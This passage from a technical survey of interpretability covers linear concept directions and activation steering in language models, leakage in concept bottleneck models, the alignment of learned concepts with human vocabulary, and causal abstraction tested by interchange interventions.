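| Object hue | −0.3 at hue 0, 6.0 at 0.2, −0.5 at 0.5, −5.6 at 0.7 | 0.86 |

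The results for shape largely match the theory's prediction. The readings for each shape lie near their own level, and the two models' readings nearly agree after rescaling and shifting. The correlation of 0.53 for scale is hard to reconcile with the readings, which fall at every step in both models and vary little around each average. The negative sign for orientation doesn't matter, because the direction in which the readings increase is arbitrary.

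The readings for orientation and hue are more of a problem. The orientation direction tracks how far the scene is turned but hardly distinguishes left from right, so its reading doesn't give the angle. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, where 0 and 0.5 are opposite colours, yet their average readings are almost the same. A circle seen edge-on would give the same pattern, because points on its near and far sides overlap. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that hue is not atomic, because describing a colour usually takes at least two numbers.

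### Reading a concept and changing it

The direction that gives a concept's value need not be the direction to move in to change that value. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, Z₁ and Z₂, and two atoms, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), so that the first concept's value is Z₁ and the second's is Z₁ + Z₂. Raising the first value by one while leaving the second unchanged requires a move of (1, −1), which is not in the direction of a₁.

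| Step added to the representation | Change in first concept | Change in second concept |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which is a₁ itself | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Moving along a₁ changes both concepts, and the step that changes only the first is (1, −1). The correct step depends on which other concepts have to stay fixed. If the second atom were (0, 1), the correct step would be (1, 0). The reading vector a₁, however, gives the first concept's value whatever the other atoms are.

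This distinction matters for steering, in which people add a vector to a language model's internal activity to change how it answers. A common recipe takes pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, records the model's activity on each, and averages the differences. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, another version of their paper, Rajendran and colleagues explain why this works. They argue that the parts of the differences perpendicular to the truthfulness atom a vary from pair to pair and cancel out. The average is then parallel to a, which they call the optimal steering vector.

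The two atoms above provide a check. Let a₁ be truthfulness and a₂ be formality, and suppose that the two answers in each pair differ only in truthfulness. Each difference must leave the formality reading unchanged, so each difference, and therefore their average, is a multiple of (1, −1), which isn't parallel to a₁. The component perpendicular to a₁ has the same sign in every pair, so it doesn't cancel in the average. Because this component keeps formality constant, the average difference is a good steering vector here.

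Even when the two vectors are parallel, they are parallel only in some choices of coordinates. Suppose the atom and the average difference are both (1, 1), so that adding the difference raises the reading by 2. If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the difference becomes (2, 1), and the atom must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. Adding the difference still raises the reading by 2, but the vectors are no longer parallel. The theorem gives no basis for preferring either description, because it allows any invertible linear change of the latent space, and such a change need not preserve right angles.

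Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule for how steps and reading vectors change when an invertible matrix T transforms the representation. A step v becomes Tv, but a reading vector w becomes T⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of T times w. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning reading vectors into steps that is consistent with all such changes turns every vector into zero. Steps and reading vectors are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

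A trained network has fixed coordinates, so angles inside it are definite, but whether they reflect what the network computes depends on where they are measured. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the attention mechanism compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. As Yao and colleagues point out, angles among the queries are therefore a property of one set of weights and not of the function the network computes. The same change does not affect the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

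Rajendran and colleagues give a better argument in the conference version of their paper. They acknowledge that the angles between concepts are not identifiable, and they justify the average difference directly, without using angles. If every pair moves truthfulness from its false value to its true one, so does the average difference. Other concepts stay the same if the two answers in each pair match on them, or if the mismatches are random and average out to zero. The argument requires well-chosen pairs. If the true answers tend to be longer than the false ones, the average difference will also push the model towards longer answers.

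### An inner product that encodes separate change

Somebody who wants to turn reading vectors into steps has to add an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, but other rules are possible. For the two atoms above, one can use

$$\langle u, v\rangle_G = u^\top G\, v, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

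Under this rule, the steps that each change one concept, (1, −1) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Multiplying by G also turns each step into the reading vector for the same concept, since G(1, −1) = (1, 0) = a₁ and G(0, 1) = (1, 1) = a₂. Taking the inner product of a representation with either step therefore reads the concept that the step changes.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose such a rule for language models. They define concepts through counterfactual pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in gender. A language model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next word as another, and their inner product determines the word's probability. Park and colleagues define linear representation separately in each of the two spaces, and connect one definition to reading concepts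 with probes and the other to steering. Their causal inner product joins the two definitions and makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Roughly, two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, as a word's gender can vary independently of whether the word is English or French.

The model's behaviour alone cannot supply this rule. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every next-word probability stays the same if one transforms all the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the text vectors by its inverse transpose. To choose one of these equivalent descriptions, Park and colleagues add a judgement about which concepts can change separately. Their judgement concerns the words a model might produce, whereas the causal account rests on the same kind of judgement about the variables that produced the data. The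 geometric account can do without such judgements only if nobody wants to change a concept.

Park and colleagues found linear representations of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2, and they report that the choice of inner product is fundamental to the relationship between reading and steering. A later paper by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested it on more than 900 concepts in two newer models. The perpendicular directions in these results are weaker evidence than they may seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Some of this is expected in high dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions,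 the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so they are nearly perpendicular whatever they represent.

### A steering test on truthfulness

Rajendran and colleagues tested their ideas on LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They built on Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues (2023) that adds a steering vector to selected parts of the model while it answers. Their variant, the steering matrix, computes a different vector for each question by giving more weight to answer pairs from similar questions. The last column of the table shows how far the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary web text moved from their original values.

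| Steering | Multiple-choice accuracy | Change to the model (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Reading vector of a truthfulness probe | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Average difference of answer pairs | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The average difference did better than the probe's reading vector, as expected if the vector for reading a concept isn't the best one for changing it. But it also changed the model more, and the strength settings differed, so the table doesn't show why it did better. The gain from steering matrices is smaller than its margin of error of 2 percentage points over three runs, and the matrices changed the model the most. Rajendran and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. The model is several generations old, and these results don't show how well such steering would work on a current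 one.

Two findings from the original work by Li and colleagues complicate the view of truthfulness as a single direction. They found a direction that separated true answers from false ones, but after they removed it, a second direction perpendicular to the first was still informative. Truthfulness may therefore need several atoms. They also found that stronger steering made the model more truthful but less helpful. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that truthfulness and helpfulness share some atoms. The formality example offers another explanation. Even when two concepts share no atoms, a step that changes the first can also change the second, unless it is the particular step that holds the second fixed.

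### Are concepts linear in real networks?

The theorem assumes that the concepts are linear in some latent space, and Rajendran and colleagues rely on experiments to support that assumption. Researchers have been finding directions that correspond to concepts for more than a decade. In early word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists later examples from models trained on sequences, including the state of a board in the game Othello, the truth of statements, longitude and latitude, and years of birth and death. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem according to which, under certain conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have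 a given linear property or none do.

Engels and colleagues accept these results but deny that every concept lies along a line. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature that needs more than one dimension is one that can't be split into simpler features in either way. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent, and a set of dog breeds with one direction for each is reducible because the breeds are never active together. Points spread evenly round a circle are irreducible. However one rotates the axes, a point at the far right must be at middle height, so the horizontal position carries information about the vertical one.

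Engels and colleagues found such features using sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's activity into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at the shape each group traced out. In GPT-2, a small early language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The researchers intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday, and concluded that the models use the circles to compute the answers.

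No single direction can represent such a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced around it, then measuring position along the line through Monday and the centre gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, as it does Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Adding a fixed vector also fails to move every day forward. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so a vector that moves Monday forward moves Thursday back. Moving every day forward takes a rotation. More recent work, such as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), has begun to steer along curved paths of this kind.

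Defenders of linearity reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is as linear as a line. Engels and colleagues agree, and by "non-linear" they mean only that the feature is not one-dimensional. Yao and colleagues also treat circular features as compatible with linear representation, because an invertible linear map turns planes into planes. The reply also fits Rajendran and colleagues' definition, which allows a concept to be a matrix with two rows. "Day of the week" would then be a two-dimensional concept, and each day would be one of its values.

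The theorem is harder to extend to the weekday plane. It recovers atoms, and it requires that for any two atoms, some dataset filters on one and not the other. The two atoms of the weekday plane would be something like the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle. People who collect texts about Tuesdays fix both positions at once, and they wouldn't naturally collect texts by horizontal position alone. The condition therefore fails for the natural datasets, and the theorem as stated guarantees nothing about the weekday plane. Recovering the plane without any particular axes would be enough, but that would take a different theorem.

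The number of concepts that can be changed separately is also limited. Many researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Five chosen atoms can still be linearly independent in such a network, so the theorem could apply to them. But if the remaining features' reading vectors span the whole space, no nonzero step leaves all of those features unchanged. Steering one concept would then always disturb others, at best only slightly.

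Researchers still disagree about whether these circles are continuous. Engels and colleagues reported that the day circle in Mistral 7B does represent time as continuous, as if there were meaningful points between Monday and Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this with natural text. A point that seems to lie between two days could be partway round the ring, or the preceding words could simply have shifted all seven days together. To separate these possibilities, the study takes excerpts that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn, so that all seven representations share the same context. It also finds that the model's readout is more sensitive between the days than at them, which would fit seven separate categories better than a smooth cycle. Even if the days are seven points with nothing meaningful between them, no single vector will move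 each day to the next as long as those points go round in a plane.

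## The concept-based account, second form: concepts people can name

The vocabulary-based account starts with names people already use, whereas on the geometric account a method recovers a direction and somebody names it afterwards. A radiologist reading a knee x-ray already has words for what she sees, such as "bone spur", and a network's concepts help her only if they mean what her words mean. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older way to get such a network, which is to train it with those words as labels.

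### Training a network on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder g turns the image x into a short list of numbers, one for each named concept. A predictor f then computes the answer from those numbers alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Developers train the model on images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three different ways and compared the resulting models with an ordinary network that had no concepts.

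| Training | What the predictor learns from | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The concept values people recorded | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The outputs of a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The outputs of an encoder that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept models did about as well as the ordinary network on the knee task and worse on the bird task, where joint training closed most of the gap. Joint training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. When λ is small, the encoder can therefore learn less accurate concepts if they reduce the error in the answer.

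People can also correct such a model. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that number, and the predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the recorded values for the predicted ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, independent training gave the best results, as expected, since its predictor had learned from true values. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1, the true values made the predictions slightly worse because the predictor had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

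Koh and colleagues call these corrections interventions, but they stress that the corrections change the model, not the knee. Suppose that swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can rightly raise the predicted grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds artificial test data for these models, uses the same two-part design and lists a second kind of intervention, in which a user edits the input so that a concept appears or disappears, for example by painting streaks onto a photograph of a skin lesion. This is closer to what the causal account means by an intervention, though it still changes only the picture of the lesion.

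### Naming concepts after training

Another family of methods looks for named concepts in already trained networks, most of which have no bottleneck. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, TCAV starts from labelled examples of a concept, uses a linear classifier to find the matching direction in the network's activity, and scores the concept by how much changing its activation affects the prediction. Its concepts are therefore directions, as on the geometric account, but people choose them by labelling examples.

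The network may not contain the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read. Koh and colleagues trained such classifiers on their ordinary bird network and got 9 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. The previous section's distinction between reading a concept and changing it also matters for TCAV's scores. If a step along the "striped" direction also changes the network's reading of "four-legged", part of the score for stripes may be due to legs.

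Marconato and colleagues distinguish two ways such an explanation can fail. It can be unfaithful, using concepts that match the reader's words but play little part in the network's computation, or it can describe the computation accurately in terms that don't match the reader's words. A bottleneck seems to prevent the first failure, because every prediction has to pass through the named concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that their values represent what the names suggest.

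### Why correct labels are not enough

Koh and colleagues judge the match between learned and human concepts by concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the encoder gets right. A made-up encoder for the printed objects shows what this measure can miss. Suppose its "red" output takes these values:

| Object | "Red" output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Large and red | 0.9 | Red |
| Small and red | 0.8 | Red |
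| Large and not red | 0.2 | Not red |
| Small and not red | 0.1 | Not red |

Every rounded value is correct, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. But anyone who knows the four values can also tell the object's size. A predictor trained to reject small objects could do so perfectly using "red" alone, and its explanation would give their colour as the reason. Researchers call it concept leakage when a learned concept carries information it isn't supposed to encode.

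Marconato and colleagues give an example from dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes. An encoder learns shape and size from full labels, on images where the shape is always in the centre. Its developers then freeze it and train a predictor to tell from its outputs whether a shape is nearer the top-right corner or the bottom-left one. Shape and size give no information about position, so the predictor should do no better than guessing. When leakage occurs, it does better, because the outputs for shape and size also vary with position.

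Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) found strong signs of leakage in the knee models. They trained each model with a single concept, which should make it much worse at predicting the grade. Predictors given the true value of one concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Their single concept value, though labelled as one clinical sign, therefore contained most of the information they used to predict the grade.

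They concluded that sequential training avoids this, because the encoder is finished before it could learn anything about the answer. Their results leave some doubt, since the sequential models had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, though usually by a small margin. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak a lot of information. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their labels carried no information. A predictor given only the encoder's two probabilities still told odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

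It could do so because an encoder gives a slightly higher probability of "four" to digits that look more like a four, so the output shows roughly where an image lies among all the images. In these data, an image's position along the direction of greatest variation was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy, and the output for "four" closely followed that position. Meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, leaked information in the same way.

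Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The signs of those two numbers determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer is yes half the time. The best possible AUC from those signs alone is therefore 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the sign of the missing number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

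Mahinpei and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both failed. They first gave the model a spare, unlabelled output to hold the missing concept, but the trained model did not consistently use it for that. They then tried concept whitening, which removes the correlations between concepts, but they could still predict each concept from the outputs meant for others. Uncorrelated outputs can still carry information about each other. The method also checks purity on a one-number summary of each concept, while the predictor uses many numbers.

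Rounding the concept probabilities to yes or no works better. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, used artificial data in which the concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high when the predictor received probabilities, but fell to about 0.5 when it received only yes-or-no answers. However, each rounded answer still indicates which side of a line an image lies on, and enough such answers locate the image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

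The problem can also come from the labels. Koh and colleagues found the bird attribute labels noisy, so they replaced each one with the most common label for the species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even one with white wings. An encoder could then predict the attributes correctly by recognising the species from the beak and outputting the attributes assigned to that species. This may partly explain why Margeloiu and colleagues, using saliency maps, found that the prediction for "leg colour" did not depend on the pixels of the leg. They warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this kind of model, so the maps alone are not conclusive.

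### Measuring leakage, and a case for tolerating it

Recent work measures leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage that Parisini et al. and Makonnen et al. distinguished in 2025. Let Cᵢ be the human label for a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the answer. Then there is leakage between concepts, or leakage about the task, when respectively

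$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The right-hand sides allow for real correlations in the data. If large objects tend to be red, a "large" output without leakage will still carry some information about redness, and only the excess counts as leakage. In the experiment with three numbers, the sign of one number gives 0.19 bits about a 1-bit answer, so an output for that sign leaks if it gives more than 0.19 bits. In practice the model's representation is usually continuous and often has many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

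The definitions apply to one concept at a time, so they can miss information that appears only when two concepts are combined. Suppose one output also records whether a certain pixel is bright, and another also records whether that pixel's brightness matches the missing concept. If the pixel is bright in a random half of the images, neither output alone gives any information about the missing concept, but the two together reveal it. The definitions can also count a harmless output as leaky. If people label objects only as large or small, and the answer depends on exact size, then an output that reports exact size counts as leaky because it carries more information than the label, even though it tracks only size.

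Espinosa Zarlenga argues mainly that some leakage is worth having. A list of concepts is complete if the image gives no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. Real lists are seldom complete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts. On the bird data, the training methods that limit leakage lost the most accuracy as he removed concepts. He calls leakage benign when it makes up for missing concepts without interfering with manual corrections to the concepts. He argues that training can encourage this kind of leakage by also minimising the model's error when every concept has its true value.

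This argument is good for a user who wants accurate answers and reliable corrections, but weaker for one who wants to know why the model gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, leaky or not. But if a predictor received only true yes-or-no values, it would make more mistakes, and the user could still trace each one to the concepts. With benign leakage, the user can't fully trace an answer this way, because part of the reason for it isn't a concept on the list.

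### When a name carries over

Marconato and colleagues try to say exactly when a name fits. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which sets one factor that she understands, and a screen that shows the network's representation. She turns the redness knob, sees the second number move, and calls it "redness". They call a representation aligned if this works (the word has nothing to do here with making AI systems follow human intentions). Each learned concept Mⱼ must have the form

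$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

Here π(j) picks out the one factor that the number stands for, μⱼ turns the factor's value into the number, and Nⱼ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- D1: as long as the chosen factor stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change leaves Mⱼ as it was. Every factor that the person can name must also have at least one number of its own.
- D2: as the chosen factor rises, the average of Mⱼ over the noise always rises or always falls.

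The table applies them to four possible numbers that somebody might want to call "redness", on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Number | Ignores the other factors (D1) | Moves one way (D2) | On turning redness up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the redness, with some noise | Yes | Yes | It rises on average |
| (Redness − 5)² | Yes | No | It falls, then rises |
| Always 7 | Yes | No | Nothing happens |
| Size plus redness | No | Not applicable | It rises, but the size knob raises it too |

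Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement in the causal sense, the condition that PIDA tests. Alignment also requires D2, so it is strictly stronger than disentanglement. The second row shows why they add D2. The number (redness − 5)² depends on redness alone, but it is 4 for a redness of either 3 or 7, so nobody could work out the shade from it. CLIP's direction for scene orientation, which gave similar readings for left and right turns, would fail D2 for the same reason.

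The proof of equivalence covers only the part of D1 that forbids mixing, so the rule that every nameable factor must have a number is an additional requirement. This rule excludes the encoder that outputs size twice and omits redness, just as D2 excludes the one that outputs 7 for every picture.

Alignment would also reduce the number of labelled examples needed to name concepts after training. Marconato and colleagues estimate that if a network holds ℓ yes-or-no concepts in scrambled form, it may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples to unscramble them, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If the representation is aligned, changing each concept once is enough to find the matching number, so the examples needed grow only in proportion to the number of concepts. People can manage with less than perfect alignment. A model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe needs "red" to mean red, but it doesn't matter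 what its colour concept does with blue.

### Concepts that take several numbers

Some concepts, such as shape (cube, ball, cylinder), have no natural order, so D2 cannot apply to them. Networks commonly give each shape its own number. Marconato and colleagues therefore define alignment for blocks of variables as well. Each block of numbers in the representation may depend on only one block of human concepts, but mixing within a block is allowed. For example, a network could store an object's position as a distance and an angle while a person thinks of left–right and up–down, and the whole block could still be called "position". The circle of weekdays from the previous section fits this definition better than it fits a single direction.

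This form replaces D2 with the requirement that the map within each block be invertible on average and simple enough for the person to predict what a change will do. Some invertible maps are too complicated for that, even when they only move points around a picture. The requirement also limits what may share a block. If "nose shape" and "sky colour" shared one, a reader would struggle to tell which of them had changed.

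The definition depends mostly on this second condition. The blended encoder, which reports size plus redness and size minus redness, would be aligned by blocks if size and redness counted as one block, since its map is invertible. Anyone who can add and subtract could also predict its outputs. The only reason to reject it is that people don't think of size and redness as belonging together, which no formula in the definition establishes. Marconato and colleagues accept that what a person can predict depends on her knowledge and limits, and their preprint suggests using user studies to find out.

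### What the leakage theorem proves

Marconato and colleagues also connect alignment with leakage. They divide the factors into those the concepts should encode and the rest, written G₋I, and they consider an answer Y that depends only on the rest. They then set the rest by force, so that no common cause can link them to the concepts. In the dSprites case this means moving the shapes around without regard to their shape or size. Leakage Λ is the improvement that the concepts allow over the best guess made without them, measured by average log-likelihood:

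$$\Lambda = \max_{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\lambda(Y \mid X)\big] - \max_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log r_\gamma(Y)\big]$$

The predictor q sees the picture X only through the learned concepts M, and r sees nothing. They prove that

$$I(M; Y) \le \Lambda \le I(G_{-I}; Y)$$

and that Λ is zero if M carries no information about G₋I. An aligned representation meets that condition, so it cannot leak. This result holds, and it bears on the dispute about what causes leakage. Lockhart and colleagues blame the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, while Marconato and colleagues blame the failure to keep irrelevant factors out. The digit experiments fit both descriptions. Continuous outputs give the extra information an easy way through, but a continuous output that tracked only its own factor would leak nothing, and a large enough set of yes-or-no outputs can leak too.

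In both the preprint and the published article, Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that if Λ is zero, the concepts contain no information about the irrelevant factors. They derive this from the data-processing inequality, which they apply as I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G₋I), but the inequality runs the other way. Y depends only on G₋I, so the concepts can be informative about Y only through the information they contain about G₋I, which means I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G₋I).

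The dSprites case gives a counterexample. Let the horizontal position h and the vertical position v each be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and let the answer be "top right" when h + v is positive and "bottom left" otherwise. Suppose the "size" output also encodes h − v. For any value of h − v, the sum h + v is as likely to be positive as negative, so the output doesn't help predict the answer and Λ is zero. But the output still contains information about position, and if the task changes to telling top left from bottom right, it gives the answer every time. A zero on one task therefore shows only that the concepts contain no irrelevant information that helps with that task. They are free of irrelevant information if Λ is zero for every answer that depends on the irrelevant factors, which is far more than anyone can test.

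The same three researchers had already designed GlanceNets, a model meant to prevent leakage, in 2022. It combines a variational autoencoder with some concept labels, which push the representation towards both D1 and D2, and it predicts the answer with a simple linear layer. This prevents leakage only on images like those it was trained on. An encoder trained only on centred shapes, for example, may not keep size and position separate near the edge of the picture. GlanceNets therefore include a detector for unfamiliar inputs and give no answer when it is triggered. Marconato and colleagues criticise the design for needing a fair number of labels and for aligning the representation with generative factors instead of the reader's concepts.

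### Whose concepts?

The knob test assumed that the person understands some of the generative factors. Often her concepts H are different variables, and then an encoder can be disentangled with respect to G without being aligned with H, or the reverse. As a simplified example, suppose pictures vary in the amounts of a red and a green pigment, and an observer who can't tell red from green sees only the total. An encoder that outputs the two amounts separately is perfectly disentangled, but its "red" number can change between two pictures that look the same to her, and she has no word for the difference. An encoder that outputs only the total matches her concept exactly, but it fails the causal test because it mixes two factors. Alignment is stronger than disentanglement only when both are measured against the same variables.

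Experts and laypeople differ in a similar way. To explain a diagnosis to a doctor, a model may need the term "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A representation that recovered the biological processes behind a ripening apple might suit a botanist, while a shopper would want "red". Concept labels usually come from existing collections rather than from the person who will read the explanation, so even a representation that matches the labels perfectly may not match that reader's vocabulary.

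It is also less clear how to intervene on a human concept. The observer's concepts are effects of the picture, so forcing "red" to a value would change her verdict but not the picture or the network's representation. To run the test, somebody has to change the apple or its picture so that she calls it redder, and there is more than one way to do that. Painting the apple changes only its colour, whereas letting it ripen may also change its size and skin texture. A number that tracked skin texture would change when the apple ripened but not when it was painted, so it would look like "red" in only one version of the test. Choosing between the versions requires some knowledge of how apples come to be red.

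## Causal abstraction: concepts as variables in the model's own computation

In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple causal model of how a neural network might do a task. They then overwrite part of the network's activity partway through its computation and check whether the network responds as the simple model predicts. Anyone with a copy of the network can easily change a single number inside it, whereas it is hard to make an apple redder without changing anything else about it. On this account, a concept is a variable in the simple model that has a counterpart inside the network.

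Causal representation learning looks for the hidden variables that produced the data. In causal abstraction, the detailed model is the network itself. Researchers know it perfectly, as Lorenz and Tull point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), but it contains far too much detail to understand. A variable found through causal abstraction need not match anything in the world. If the people who labelled a set of knee x-rays often mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a network trained on their labels might compute a single variable that covers both. That variable would be a real part of the network's computation, although no single factor in the knee corresponds to it.

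### Two routes to the same result

The central requirement comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017), which examines when two causal models with different levels of detail can describe the same system. One of its examples is total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. They tested diets that raised or lowered it, and some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found the opposite. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which reduces it.

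Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each unit of LDL adds one point to a person's risk and each unit of HDL removes one. In the detailed model, a diet that raises LDL by 10 adds 10 points, and a diet that raises HDL by 10 removes 10. In a simpler model where total cholesterol is the only cause, both diets become the same intervention, "raise the total by 10", so no equation can give the right effect for both. The total would be a good variable if LDL and HDL had the same effect per unit.

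The total fails a test of consistency. Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions. Consistency requires that, for every input x and every intervention i under consideration,

$$\tau\big(L_{do(i)}(x)\big) = H_{do(\omega(i))}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result (the left side) must give the same result as translating first and then intervening in the simple model (the right side). Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for probability distributions. The version above is for models without randomness, which is the usual case when the detailed model is a trained network.

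*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the condition is too easy to satisfy if one may freely choose the two maps and the list of interventions. In one example, X₁ causes X₂ in the first model, while neither variable affects the other in the second. If the only interventions allowed on the second model set both variables to the same value, each model counts as a transformation of the other, because the list omits the intervention that would distinguish them. Even two unrelated models can satisfy the condition if there are no interventions and each model is only ever in one state.

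Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine which interventions correspond, and they require τ to reach every state of the simple model. In constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most useful, one also divides the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, and ignores any left over. For example, a model of 99 voters could become a model of three group totals. For a neural network, the groups are sets of neurons.

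### Swapping activity between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this definition into an experiment on networks. Their introductory example is a network that receives three whole numbers x, y and z and outputs their sum. Somebody suspects that it first computes S = x + y at some group of neurons, which we can call L₁, and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

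1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at L₁. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for S = 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activity at L₁ with the recorded activity before the network continues.
3. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction. With S forced to 9 and z still equal to 3, the simple model gives 12.

The network's ordinary output for (1, 2, 3) is 6, so an output of 12 shows that L₁ influences the answer in the predicted way. But one such result doesn't prove much. The table gives the output for several things L₁ might contain, first with activity from (4, 5, 6) and then from (4, 6, 9).

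| What L₁ contributes to the output | Output with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activity from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x and y as two separate numbers | 12 | 13 |

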